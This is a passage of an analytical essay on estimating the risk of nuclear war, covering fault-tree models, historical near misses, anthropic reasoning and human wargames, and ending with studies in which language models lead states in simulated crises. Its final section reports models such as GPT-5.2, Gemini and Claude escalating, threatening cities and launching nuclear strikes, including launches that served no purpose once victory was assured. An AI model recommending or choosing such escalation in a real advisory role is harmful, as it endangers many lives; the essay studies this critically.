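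| The same chance during a crisis | 50% on average | No cases |

Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from these ranges. The median risk was 0.9% a year and the mean was 2%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders never believe a false alarm in calm times, the median falls to 0.3% and the mean to 1%. Crises therefore account for about half the mean risk, although with these inputs the two countries are in crisis for only about half a day a year on average.

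The chance that leaders would launch is the weakest part of the calculation. Barrett and colleagues began by treating every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then adjusted for the number of times leaders had faced such an alarm without launching. After n such cases, the average estimate is 1/(n + 2), which is 1/2 with no cases and 1/3 with one. Neither figure is based on a study of how leaders behave.

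The single case is the Norwegian rocket of 1995, and Podvig doubts that President Yeltsin used his nuclear briefcase that day. Removing this case would raise the estimate for calm times from 33% to 50%, so a historical correction that made the incident look less alarming would increase the calculated risk of war.

Barrett and colleagues also assumed that Soviet and Russian procedures were roughly equivalent to American ones, and that both countries might launch before the apparent attack arrived. The second assumption conflicts with Podvig's account of Soviet plans in the early 1980s, which required confirmed nuclear explosions before a launch. The alarm rates were already three decades old because the American warning command had stopped publishing them. These problems could make the estimate too high, but the model also leaves out many ways a war could start by mistake. Barrett and colleagues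 therefore advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to any one number.

As a check, they noted that the warning systems had operated for 37 years without such a war, which gives an upper bound of 8% a year. Their mean of 2% is well below that. By 2026 the period without such a war had reached 51 years and the bound had fallen to 5.7%, slightly below the top of their range. The additional years give almost no reason to raise the bottom of the range.

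A model like this may be more useful for comparing policies. In this model, moving both countries' missile submarines far from each other's coasts cuts the median risk from 0.9% to 0.3%, because leaders would have longer to identify a false alarm. Moving the submarines could be a good idea even if both percentages are wrong. RAND, a research organisation that later published fault trees for the same problem, found that the United States did not appear to have any consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

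### Why counting incidents is not enough

Baum and colleagues widened the approach to 14 routes to nuclear war. A state knowingly strikes first in six of them and wrongly believes it is already under nuclear attack in the other eight. They also collected 60 historical incidents, including the bombing of Japan in 1945, and matched them to the routes.

They did not calculate a probability, because they thought it would require too much guesswork. They also didn't rate how close each incident came to war, because experts disagree about that. For example, the Chatham House report and Tertrais drew opposite lessons from much the same history.

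A longer list of incidents does not improve the estimate without a judgement of how close each one came to war. Suppose there were 40 serious incidents in 80 years and none led to war. The upper bound on the risk per incident is 7.2%. At one incident every two years, that is 3.6% a year, almost exactly the bound we get from the 80 years alone. If historians found another 40 incidents, the bound per incident would roughly halve, but incidents would be twice as frequent, so the yearly bound would barely change.

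Dividing the incidents into stages does not solve the problem either. If 10 of the 40 got past a first check and a second check stopped all 10, the second check has been tested only 10 times. Its failure rate could be as high as 26%, which again allows an annual risk of about 3%. For a better estimate, an analyst needs separate evidence about the last barrier, such as engineering tests of a physical lock or a plan that forbids launching before an explosion.

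The list also depends on what governments disclose. Baum and colleagues expect that they found a relatively large share of American incidents, because the United States is more open than most nuclear powers. They found no case of a nuclear weapon exploding by accident on foreign soil, but that does not make the risk zero. In their entry on Petrov, they write that he declined to report the alarm to his superiors, which conflicts with Podvig's account. An analyst who relied on their version would count a different number of remaining barriers than one who relied on Podvig's.

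### What happens if software replaces the officer?

Even a perfect estimate of past risk would apply only to the checks that were in place at the time. Suppose a serious false alarm reaches an officer once every ten years on average. The officer wrongly confirms 5% of these alarms, and each wrong confirmation leads to war. The annual risk of war is then 10% × 5%, or 0.5%. If the government replaces the officer with software that wrongly confirms 30% of these alarms, the annual risk rises to 10% × 30%, or 3%.

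| Who checks the alarm | Failure rate | Annual risk | Chance of 80 years without war |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer | 5% | 0.5% | 67% |
| Software | 30% | 3% | 9% |
| Better software | 1% | 0.1% | 92% |
| Two officers who judge independently, either of whom can stop the alarm | 5% each | 0.025% | 98% |
| Two officers who both accept the first software's verdict | 30% together | 3% | 9% |

Over 80 years, the officer would have faced about eight alarms. If no war followed, that is modest evidence that the officer is reliable, but no evidence about the software, which was not yet in use. Nobody could detect the change from the upper bound of 3.7%, because both 0.5% and 3% fall below it. A government that waited for experience to rule out a 3% risk would need almost a century without war after installing the software.

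The same reasoning applies if the software is better than the officer. A system that fails 1% of the time would cut the annual risk to 0.1%, and the historical record could not show that either. Software might also prevent false alarms. If it made them six times rarer, even the version that fails 30% of the time would leave the annual risk at 0.5%. But a low rate of wrongly confirmed alarms is not enough to recommend a system, because software that rejected every alarm would have a low rate too, and it would miss a real attack.

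The two-officer rows show why multiplying the barriers' failure rates can understate the risk. If two independent checks each fail in 5% of alarms, both fail in one alarm in 400 on average. If both officers rely on the same software, the second check adds nothing. To calculate the joint risk correctly, analysts need to know how often the second check fails when the first has failed.

### Why near misses reassure people

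*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, by James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz (1991), examines how organisations learn when the events that matter most to them rarely happen. One method is to treat near misses as extra experience, as aviation authorities do with near collisions. But each near collision is evidence both that the danger is real and that pilots can handle it, and the incident alone does not determine which lesson an organisation should draw.

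Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) found that people tend to draw the reassuring lesson from a near miss. In an experiment reported in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, participants judged the manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped precautions under time pressure. One group read that the mission succeeded, and a second read that it failed. A third read that a design flaw caused trouble but the spacecraft survived because of its chance position relative to the sun. The third group rated the manager about as highly as the first group did, and much more highly than the second, although the manager's decisions were the same in all three versions.

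In another of their experiments, participants had to decide whether a Mars rover should drive on through a dangerous dust storm. Those who knew the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to take the risk. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses had made the danger feel smaller.

Near misses can also make people more cautious. In later work on hurricanes and other hazards, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) found this effect when the description stressed how close the disaster had come to happening.

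It is reasonable to take some reassurance from near misses. In the fault tree, every false alarm that officers catch lowers the estimated chance that they will miss the next one. Halving the number of false alarms therefore does not halve the calculated risk, because it also leaves less evidence that the officers are reliable. The inference is sound if a dependable procedure stopped each alarm, but much weaker if a blocked stairway did. A dataset that records both only as "no war" omits the information needed to tell them apart.

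### Disasters that would leave nobody to record them

A peaceful record is also hard to trust because, as Baum and colleagues point out, a large enough nuclear war might have left nobody to study it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) developed this argument in *Anthropic Shadow*, mainly for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions. They argue that survivors will underestimate such dangers because the worst cases never appear in any survivor's past.

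In the main example from Ćirković and colleagues, an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets in this position, 500 have no eruption, and people survive on 50 of the other 500. Of the 550 planets that still have people, only 50, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true probability is 5.5 times the share that survivors see. For disasters that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence at all in estimates based on history.

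Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out half of the evidence, because long survival is also a sign that the danger is low. To see how the two effects combine, suppose people find traces of two eruptions in the past 22 periods, a frequency of 1 in 11. They want to know whether they live on a dangerous planet, where the chance of an eruption is 50% in each period, or on a safer one, where it is 1 in 11. On both planets, life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption.

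| | Dangerous planet | Safer planet |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that life survives all 22 periods | 0.0002% | 15% |
| Chance of exactly two eruptions, if life survives | 28% | 1.9% |
| Chance of survival with exactly two eruptions | 0.00006% | 0.28% |

Among planets where life survives, a history of two eruptions is about 15 times as likely on a dangerous planet as on a safer one, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. But survival is about 79,000 times as likely on the safer planet. Together, survival and the two eruptions favour the safer planet by about 5,000 to 1, so the observed frequency is a good guide.

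Thomas compares this to a study of ten people who all lived to 100 on a Mediterranean diet. Their survival is strong evidence for the diet if the researcher chose them at random when they were young, but no evidence if he picked them because they were centenarians. Thomas argues that we are not like the hand-picked centenarians. He imagines a Martian who has watched Earth from a safe distance and could have seen life there end. She and a person on Earth have the same evidence about eruptions, so they should reach the same estimate.

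The reply depends on a disputed question about how to reason from one's own existence. Some philosophers think that finding out which person you are should make you favour worlds with fewer people, which could include worlds where extinction comes early. Thomas rejects this for ordinary estimates of chance, and says the earlier papers did not discuss the choice openly. His position seems more natural, since otherwise even the odds of a coin toss could depend on how many people would live as a result.

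For nuclear war, the dispute makes little practical difference unless such a war would usually kill everyone who might study it. If researchers would survive 90% of nuclear wars, the formula used by Ćirković and colleagues implies that the record understates the risk by a factor of at most 1.11. This is much smaller than the 350-fold range in the fault-tree estimate.

The outcomes of declined options are missing for a different reason. Kennedy rejected air strikes on Cuba partly because he feared what would follow, whereas volcanoes erupt regardless of the consequences. Thomas's Martian could have observed a nuclear war that killed everyone on Earth, so no anthropic shadow would affect her estimates, but she still would not know what the air strikes would have led to. Geologists who worry about missing asteroid impacts can look for craters on the Moon, but no comparable record shows what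 would have happened if Kennedy had bombed the missile sites.

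## What do people do when they play out options that history lacks?

Governments cannot rerun the Cuban missile crisis, but they can watch what officials choose in a wargame, a structured exercise in which players make decisions in an invented conflict. Players used nuclear weapons in only two of 26 American games between 1958 and 1972. A Pentagon game in 1983 ended with half a billion simulated deaths. These results are compatible because the games differed in the crises players faced and the plans they had to follow.

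### Exploratory games and experiments

Strategists have no nuclear exchange between states to study. Games help because they produce data on human judgement, as Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, explain. Players bring professional habits and attitudes to risk that may never come up in an interview, and in the debriefing afterwards they explain how they reasoned. (For the same reason, a language model that plays a wargame provides evidence about language models, not about people.)

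Games can also cover weapons that no state has used. When the United States announced a new low-yield nuclear warhead in 2018, some analysts said it would make nuclear war more likely and others said it would strengthen deterrence. No historical data could settle the argument, so *Evidence of the unthinkable* tested the effect of such weapons in repeated games.

Most military games are exploratory. Experts play a complicated scenario once or twice, and the organisers learn which problems come up. One play can show that something is possible, but not how often it would happen, because the result may depend on one stubborn player or an unlucky move.

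In an experimental game, many teams play the same scenario and the researchers change one feature at a time. If they assign teams at random, differences in temperament tend to even out, so a consistent difference in results probably comes from the feature they changed. Rautenbach (2025) writes in *Play to prevent* that researchers have to simplify the game to make dozens or hundreds of plays practical, and so give up some realism.

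An experimental game can therefore supply some of the overlap that real crises lack, because a researcher can present a hundred teams with the same simulated nuclear threat.

### Senior officials who mostly held back

*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) draws on the largest historical collection, archival records of 26 American political-military games. Players in these games debate diplomacy as well as military moves. Some of the games had nuclear-armed opponents and others did not. Pauly examined whether players were willing to use nuclear weapons and how they explained their choices.

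Many of the players held jobs similar to the roles they played. The Sigma games on Vietnam involved the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and the Air Force general Curtis LeMay, according to the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024). During the Cuban missile crisis, a Pentagon official who had played in games designed by Thomas Schelling remarked on how realistic the games had been.

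The game records are also unusually frank. Ludvik (2019) notes in *Article Review 120* that officials who declassify game files tend to withhold details of weapons but release the players' discussions. For real crises, similar discussions are often the hardest part of the record to obtain.

Players in 12 games attributed their restraint to fear of retaliation, which Pauly classed as deterrence. In nine games they saw no practical military need for nuclear weapons, and in eight they worried about their country's reputation. Only one game contained an argument about setting a precedent, and only two or three contained ethical arguments (Ludvik gives both numbers). Players often gave several reasons in the same game. Deterrence was the only reason in five games and lack of practical need the only reason in one, so Ludvik argues that it cannot be determined from the records whether concern for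 reputation or ethics would have been enough without the other reasons.

His more serious criticism is that readers cannot tell how tempting nuclear use was in each game. Pauly's appendix describes one game only as a "Poland crisis". NATO did not intervene when Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956. If the Polish game resembled that crisis, it is hardly surprising that nobody used nuclear weapons. The 24 games without nuclear use were therefore not equally hard tests of restraint.

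At least one game, DETEX, was a hard test because its designers had tried to make small nuclear weapons look as attractive and safe as possible. Even so, the players could not see how using them would deter further attacks. Pauly coded their explanation as ambiguous, although Ludvik thinks it could count as practicality. Ludvik considers about a quarter of the coding decisions debatable, which makes the ranking of reasons less certain but does not affect the finding that players rarely used nuclear weapons.

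Results also depend on who plays. Undergraduates at Stanford University played similar games in the 1960s and were much less cautious than the officials. Researchers therefore cannot safely use students or the general public to learn what a president's advisers would do. But few senior officials have time to play, so samples of them are small. Even if the 26 games were a random sample of comparable crises, two uses of nuclear weapons would be consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 25%.

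### Proud Prophet

In June 1983, three months before Petrov's false alarm, the Pentagon began a secret game called Proud Prophet to test its actual war plans. It ran around the clock for 12 days, spread over seven weeks, with several hundred participants. According to Jones (2026), a historian of strategy at the US Army War College, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the final decisions for the American side. They acted through stand-ins, partly because Weinberger thought players would behave differently if they knew he was involved. Schelling led the umpires.

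The game began with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital. NATO took four days to identify the attacker. Soviet-led forces then invaded and used chemical weapons against NATO air bases. When the invading forces began to break through, Weinberger ordered a limited number of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team replied in kind.

Both sides moved on to larger weapons aimed at ports, bridges and other targets behind the front. They explained their intentions over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Strikes on military bases also hit cities. Weinberger finally ordered a general nuclear attack, the last stage of NATO doctrine. According to Rautenbach, the game's final message was "May you burn in hell like you are going to burn here."

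American planners had assumed that the Soviet Union would accept a ceasefire after limited nuclear strikes. The Soviet team instead retaliated massively. Weinberger and Vessey afterwards dropped several ideas, including the early use of nuclear weapons. Jones concludes that the American players had misunderstood Soviet doctrine.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The "Soviet" players were American officials and analysts following Soviet plans as American experts understood them. Their response shows that well-informed Americans playing the other side did not find the ceasefire assumption believable, but it doesn't establish what the Politburo would have done.

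The game is also better evidence about NATO's doctrine than about leaders who are free to ignore it. The American side moved through the doctrine's three stages: direct defence, deliberate escalation and general nuclear response. Kennedy, by contrast, departed from the doctrine of his day when he chose a blockade. Still, Weinberger was a real defense secretary and could have stopped, so his decisions are a reason not to assume that senior people always hold back.

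Little of the official record of Proud Prophet is public. The Pentagon released the after-action report heavily redacted and without its findings. Accounts of the game rely mainly on a book by Paul Bracken, who observed it, an interview with Phillip Karber, who helped create it, and a New York Times article. Jones says that games in 2004 and 2018 ended similarly, so Proud Prophet was not a complete anomaly. But because the organisers ran it only once, nobody can separate the effects of the doctrine, the severity of the invasion and the individual players.

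### A nuclear crisis repeated 115 times

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, simulated a much simpler crisis with 580 players in 115 teams to learn how cyber weapons affect nuclear decisions. One theory is that a government will fire first if it fears hackers could disable its nuclear forces. Another is that doubt makes governments cautious, and a third is that confidence in their own cyber weapons makes them reckless.

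Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an invented nuclear state. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirred up a revolt in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. The teams chose from 16 actions, wrote a plan and filled in surveys. They had no live opponent, and no umpire told them the results of their plans.

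Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned the teams to four conditions. Some teams had an exploit, a secret way to cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Some learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. Some were in both situations, and the rest were in neither.

| The team's exploit | The neighbour's exploit | Nuclear alert in the first scenario | Nuclear use in the second scenario |
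|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 41% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 38% | 11% |
| No | Yes | 28% | 0% |
| No | No | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 85% of teams launched air attacks and 81% put their nuclear forces on alert. Only 9% used nuclear weapons, and all of those teams had an exploit.

The results gave little support to the theory that fear leads to a first strike. Many players whose own forces were vulnerable said the vulnerability made them more cautious, because they doubted their weapons would work. Players with an exploit tended to trust it, although the instructions described both sides' exploits in almost identical, uncertain terms. In the second scenario, more than 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway.

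This confidence extended to other weapons. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of them included a cyberattack on its nuclear command network. Nineteen combined the cyberattack with other means, such as air strikes or special forces.

The evidence is stronger for some of these conclusions than for others. If nine teams used nuclear weapons and exploits made no difference, the chance that all nine had an exploit is about 1 in 500. But the difference between 21% and 11% comes from a handful of teams, and the gap in nuclear alerts could easily be chance. About 57 teams had no exploit, so even if none of them used nuclear weapons, the upper bound on their rate of use is about 5%, by the formula used earlier for years without nuclear war.

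The sample was broad, but the players were not national leaders. About 71% were American, 56% were senior professionals, and 16% had nuclear expertise. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be, so that if it had no effect, they could rule out weaker versions too. That design is less useful for estimating how much a realistic cyber weapon would increase the danger.

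Some vulnerable teams that held back from firing first still wanted to automate retaliation or let lower-level commanders launch. One told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if a cyberattack on its command network succeeded, so hackers could have triggered a nuclear strike without any further decision by the cabinet.

### How the design shapes the result

Two games at RAND in the mid-1950s show how differently people can play the same rivalry. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, a history of the games, RAND's mathematicians built a highly abstract version and its social scientists built a realistic one. Nuclear war broke out several times in the abstract game but never in the realistic one. In one session of the abstract game, the superpowers opened with hydrogen bombs, and an invented Middle Eastern power then occupied them both.

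One participant, W. P. Davison, recalled that the realistic game gave players "a sense of crushing responsibility". People who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised. Any system that learns from strategic writing may therefore be learning from people who write more boldly than they would act in office.

According to the history, realism engaged the players' emotions and moral judgement. That is plausible, but mathematicians played one game and social scientists played the other, so the difference between the games could be due to the players rather than the design. Proud Prophet was highly realistic and still ended in catastrophe, so realism does not guarantee restraint.

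Some designs don't let players make the most important decision. In *Politically unthinkable?*, Michaels (2024) argues that nuclear use is common in planners' scenarios, though it has not happened since 1945, because planners usually want to know what to do after a leader has decided to use nuclear weapons, so they assume the decision and leave out the politics that might prevent it. He argues that a credible scenario must explain why leaders would use nuclear weapons in its crisis when they did not in the Cuban missile crisis, the Yom Kippur War or the war in Ukraine.

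A recent set of games had a similarly narrow purpose. CSIS (2024) cast players as operational commanders who could recommend nuclear use or a negotiated settlement. The study examined military considerations and kept political factors to a minimum. It did not address how likely nuclear use was, so the share of games that went nuclear is not a forecast.

Sponsors can also want a particular outcome. In Millennium Challenge, a $250 million American exercise in 2002, the enemy side used commercial ships and other unconventional means to defeat a simulated US Navy battle group in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive (2024). Just Security argues that the Pentagon had decided in advance that America would win. Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine general who commanded the enemy side, wrote a 21-page critique, received no response and walked out. A dataset that recorded only the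 official winner of such games would reflect the sponsors' expectations as well as the players' decisions.

### Choices, reasons and consequences

Players know that nobody will die, and this could bias their choices in either direction. They may take risks out of curiosity, or act cautiously because colleagues and superiors are watching. Weinberger's decision to hide his role suggests he took the effect of being watched seriously. Researchers can measure some of these effects by changing the audience or the players, but they cannot reproduce the fear of a real nuclear attack.

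Games are better at showing which considerations come up than which one was decisive. Ludvik takes the near-absence of ethical arguments in Pauly's records as evidence that few policymakers felt a moral taboo against nuclear weapons. Schneider and colleagues think the taboo remained strong among their players, one of whom reported being "overruled and impeached" for advocating a nuclear attack. These views could be reconciled if, as *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* suggests, people may act on moral feelings that their professional vocabulary leaves out. Counting stated reasons would then underestimate the role of ethics. A survey answer such as "avoid catastrophic losses and deaths" could express moral concern, fear of retaliation or both.

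Later events occasionally make it possible to check a game's forecast. The Hoover Institution describes the 1964 Sigma games as a strikingly accurate forecast of how the Vietnam War might develop. That is encouraging, but people are more likely to remember accurate forecasts than wrong ones. A fair test would compare all the forecasts from similar games with what happened later, which can't be done for nuclear war because there are no later events to compare.

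Games mainly provide evidence about how often people choose each option, the first factor in the formula from the pneumonia example. They can also provide some evidence about the second factor, the risk that follows an option, because that risk depends partly on how an opponent chooses to respond. A game with a live opponent can reveal responses that planners had not considered, as Proud Prophet did. The value of such a game depends on how well the players understand the government they represent.

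Wargames cannot show what the physical and organisational consequences of war would be. In Proud Prophet, umpires judged what each attack achieved, and the half a billion deaths were a product of the simulation. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* avoided the problem by having no outcomes. Umpires in a game about Cuba would have to decide whether Soviet officers under bombardment would fire their nuclear weapons without permission, and replaying the game could not show whether the umpires were right.

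## Do language models hold back in simulated crises?

Language models have held back in some simulated crises and used nuclear weapons in others, and Kenneth Payne of King's College London has found both results. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (2025), he let models negotiate, match an opponent's move or escalate, and they escalated once in more than 700 decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had models play 21 nuclear crisis games against each other, and in 95% of them at least one side crossed his threshold for nuclear use.

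Payne used one model, Claude Sonnet 4, in both experiments. Its training was the same each time, so the difference in its behaviour must have come from the crises and how Payne presented them. This matters for decision aids because their builders and users also choose the goals, options and instructions a model receives.

### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put eight copies of a language model in charge of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every copy wrote its private reasoning and then chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers told the models in the prompt that their actions would have real consequences. They ran each of five models ten times in each of three settings: a neutral start, an invasion and a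 cyberattack.

They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. Every model escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. Yet the four models trained with human feedback rarely took violent actions. In the neutral starting scenario, GPT-4 took no violent or nuclear actions, and nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat.

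The average scores can mislead because many small steps can raise them more than a single catastrophe does. GPT-4 averaged 9.8 from the neutral start without any violence, but a government would have more reason to worry about Llama-2-Chat, which averaged 4.4 and occasionally used nuclear weapons.

Rivera and colleagues thought people would have been more cautious, but they had no human players. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared people with models directly in *Human vs. Machine*. They asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise the president during a confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated similar teams in the same crisis.

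GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the experts in how often it chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Where the models differed from the experts, they did not consistently favour force. All three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let an AI weapon handle targeting. Payne later cited this study as showing that models are significantly more aggressive than people, but the results do not support so strong a claim.

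The experts seemed more likely to stay cautious. After a cautious first move, they turned to aggressive action 65% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4 and about 85% for the other two models, although the margins of error are wide. The simulated teams also lacked human variety. When Lamparth and colleagues described every player on a team as a strict pacifist, or every player as an "aggressive sociopath", the models' choices did not change significantly.

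### Payne's nuclear tournament

For his 2026 tournament, Payne used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. The models led two invented superpowers loosely based on the Cold War rivals, one with more nuclear warheads and the other with a much larger army.

On each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models had 30 options, from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities. They saw a description of each option but not its numerical place on Payne's escalation ladder, which runs from −95 to 1,000. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

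| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each percentage is a share of 14 appearances, because a model's game against itself counts as two. Full nuclear war therefore occurred once for Gemini and twice for GPT-5.2. Only Gemini chose it, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which, according to the briefing, the side that struck first would probably survive. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and several tactical nuclear strikes in another, and the simulation's accident rule raised both moves to full nuclear war. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose full nuclear war, but he makes clear in the main text that it did not.

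The accident rule gave every nuclear-level move a 5% to 15% chance of ending up one to three steps higher than the model intended. Accidents in the game could therefore only make a crisis worse, unlike the blocked stairway on submarine B-59. Payne's prompts invited the models to consider telling the opponent when a move had been an accident, but no model ever did.

Claude never reached full nuclear war, but 14 appearances are too few to show that it never would. Its true rate could be as high as 19%, by the formula used earlier for years without nuclear war.

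The 95% figure may overstate how often models used nuclear weapons. On Payne's ladder, a threat to destroy cities ranks above a limited nuclear strike, so a model that only made the threat would still count as crossing the threshold for use. Claude described one such threat as a way to apply pressure "while staying below actual nuclear use". Payne mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

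Long games also give players more chances to use nuclear weapons. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, 9% of the human teams used them in a single decision. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If each side had an independent 9% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, they would be used in about 95% of games of that length. The crises were too different for a fair comparison, and the chances in a real game are not independent because one strike can provoke another. Still, the gap between people and models is probably smaller than the difference between 9% and 95%.

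### What deadlines changed

Deadlines made a large difference to GPT-5.2 and little to the other two models. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for nuclear use in one of six appearances and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in all eight appearances and won six. Its typical highest move rose from deploying tactical nuclear weapons to a level between threatening to destroy cities and issuing a final warning. On the last turn of a contest over mineral rights, it reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover" and chose a nuclear strike.

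Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the accompanying stories. The open-ended games were about alliances and the rise and fall of great powers. In the games with deadlines, one briefing said that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and another said that defeat would mean the end of the government and the execution or imprisonment of its leaders. These briefings could have led a model to escalate even without a time limit.

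The mineral contest is better evidence that the deadline mattered, because losing it would not have threatened the country's survival. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of these games. But the side with more territory at the deadline won the whole concession, so the all-or-nothing prize might have mattered more than the time limit. Payne also says that in early rounds of the first-strike scenario, before he enforced the deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even though the briefing urged it to attack. That would be the cleanest comparison, but he gives no figures.

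### Why no model made a concession

The models never picked any of the eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, in the tournament's 658 choices. The mildest move they chose, which they made 45 times, was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Payne classes this as the status quo, though diplomats might well call it de-escalation. But no model offered anything comparable to Kennedy's private promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

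Payne found this "somewhat alarming" and suggested that training might make escalation easier to learn than surrender, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. On each turn, the side with the more forceful move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough lead won the game. A concession therefore lost territory unless the opponent conceded even more, and the scoring did not reward a peaceful settlement. Several briefings also warned that backing down would drive away allies or invite new challenges.

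The rules cannot explain everything, because models behaved differently under the same rules. In the alliance scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities and ended after 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself in that scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, although one was slowly losing territory. Payne calls GPT-5.2's behaviour in the open-ended games passive, which is accurate by his measure of success, but a government that cared more about avoiding nuclear war than about disputed territory might have preferred it.

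### Crises in which models found a way out

Payne's 2025 experiment tested whether models share the human tendency, described by prospect theory, to take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. The models could negotiate for a guaranteed half point, match the opponent's move for a 50% chance of one point, or escalate for a 25% chance of two points. All three options were worth half a point on average.

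In three crises written in English, the models escalated in one of 720 decisions. They took more risk when the text stressed losses. In a maritime crisis, for example, the share that matched the opponent's move rose from 45% to 75%. They still avoided the riskiest option, but they took the equivalent gamble 86% of the time when the scenario was a championship game their team was losing. Payne suggests that the language of diplomacy leads models to act like responsible statesmen.

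Restraint did not put the models at a disadvantage in this experiment, because negotiation was worth as much on average as escalation. The experiment also consisted of single decisions, so no opponent could exploit a cautious choice. In the 2026 tournament, by contrast, the less forceful side lost territory.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, let a crisis develop over several turns and still saw restraint. Their models led Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute, and described their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. At first the models also set their own goals, and they avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the models avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson instructed Red to settle the dispute on its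 own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

They ran each version only a few times and are cautious in their claims. Their game differed from Payne's tournament in at least two ways, since it had no fixed goals and no menu, and they say they do not know which of these explains the different results.

### One decision in nine models

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) removed almost every practical reason for restraint. Nine models advised a country called Alpha on the last move of a ten-round contest over a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, so its opponent could not retaliate, and a launch guaranteed victory. Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians or morality. He varied the language of the prompt and whether Alpha was losing, level or already winning, and ran each combination 30 times. The table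 gives the launch rates of five of the models, first in English and then in Japanese.

| Model | Alpha is losing | The sides are level | Alpha is winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90%, 43% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97%, 90% | 93%, 17% | 40%, 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10%, 0% | 33%, 0% | 7%, 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 53%, 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 93% | 100%, 97% |

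All nine models had the same goal and the same options, so neither can explain the differences between them. When Alpha was already winning, a launch served no purpose except to remove the last doubt about the result. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in that situation, while GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in every English run. (With 30 runs, a rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 10%.)

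GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model in Payne's open-ended games, but it launched a nuclear strike in all 90 English runs of Touchent's game. That game was in its final round, required a win and attached no penalty to a strike. One of GPT-5.2's Japanese answers included the observation that the game did not model any negative consequences of launching. A model that appears cautious in one test can be extremely aggressive in another, and a developer who ran only Payne's open-ended games would have seen little sign of this aggression.

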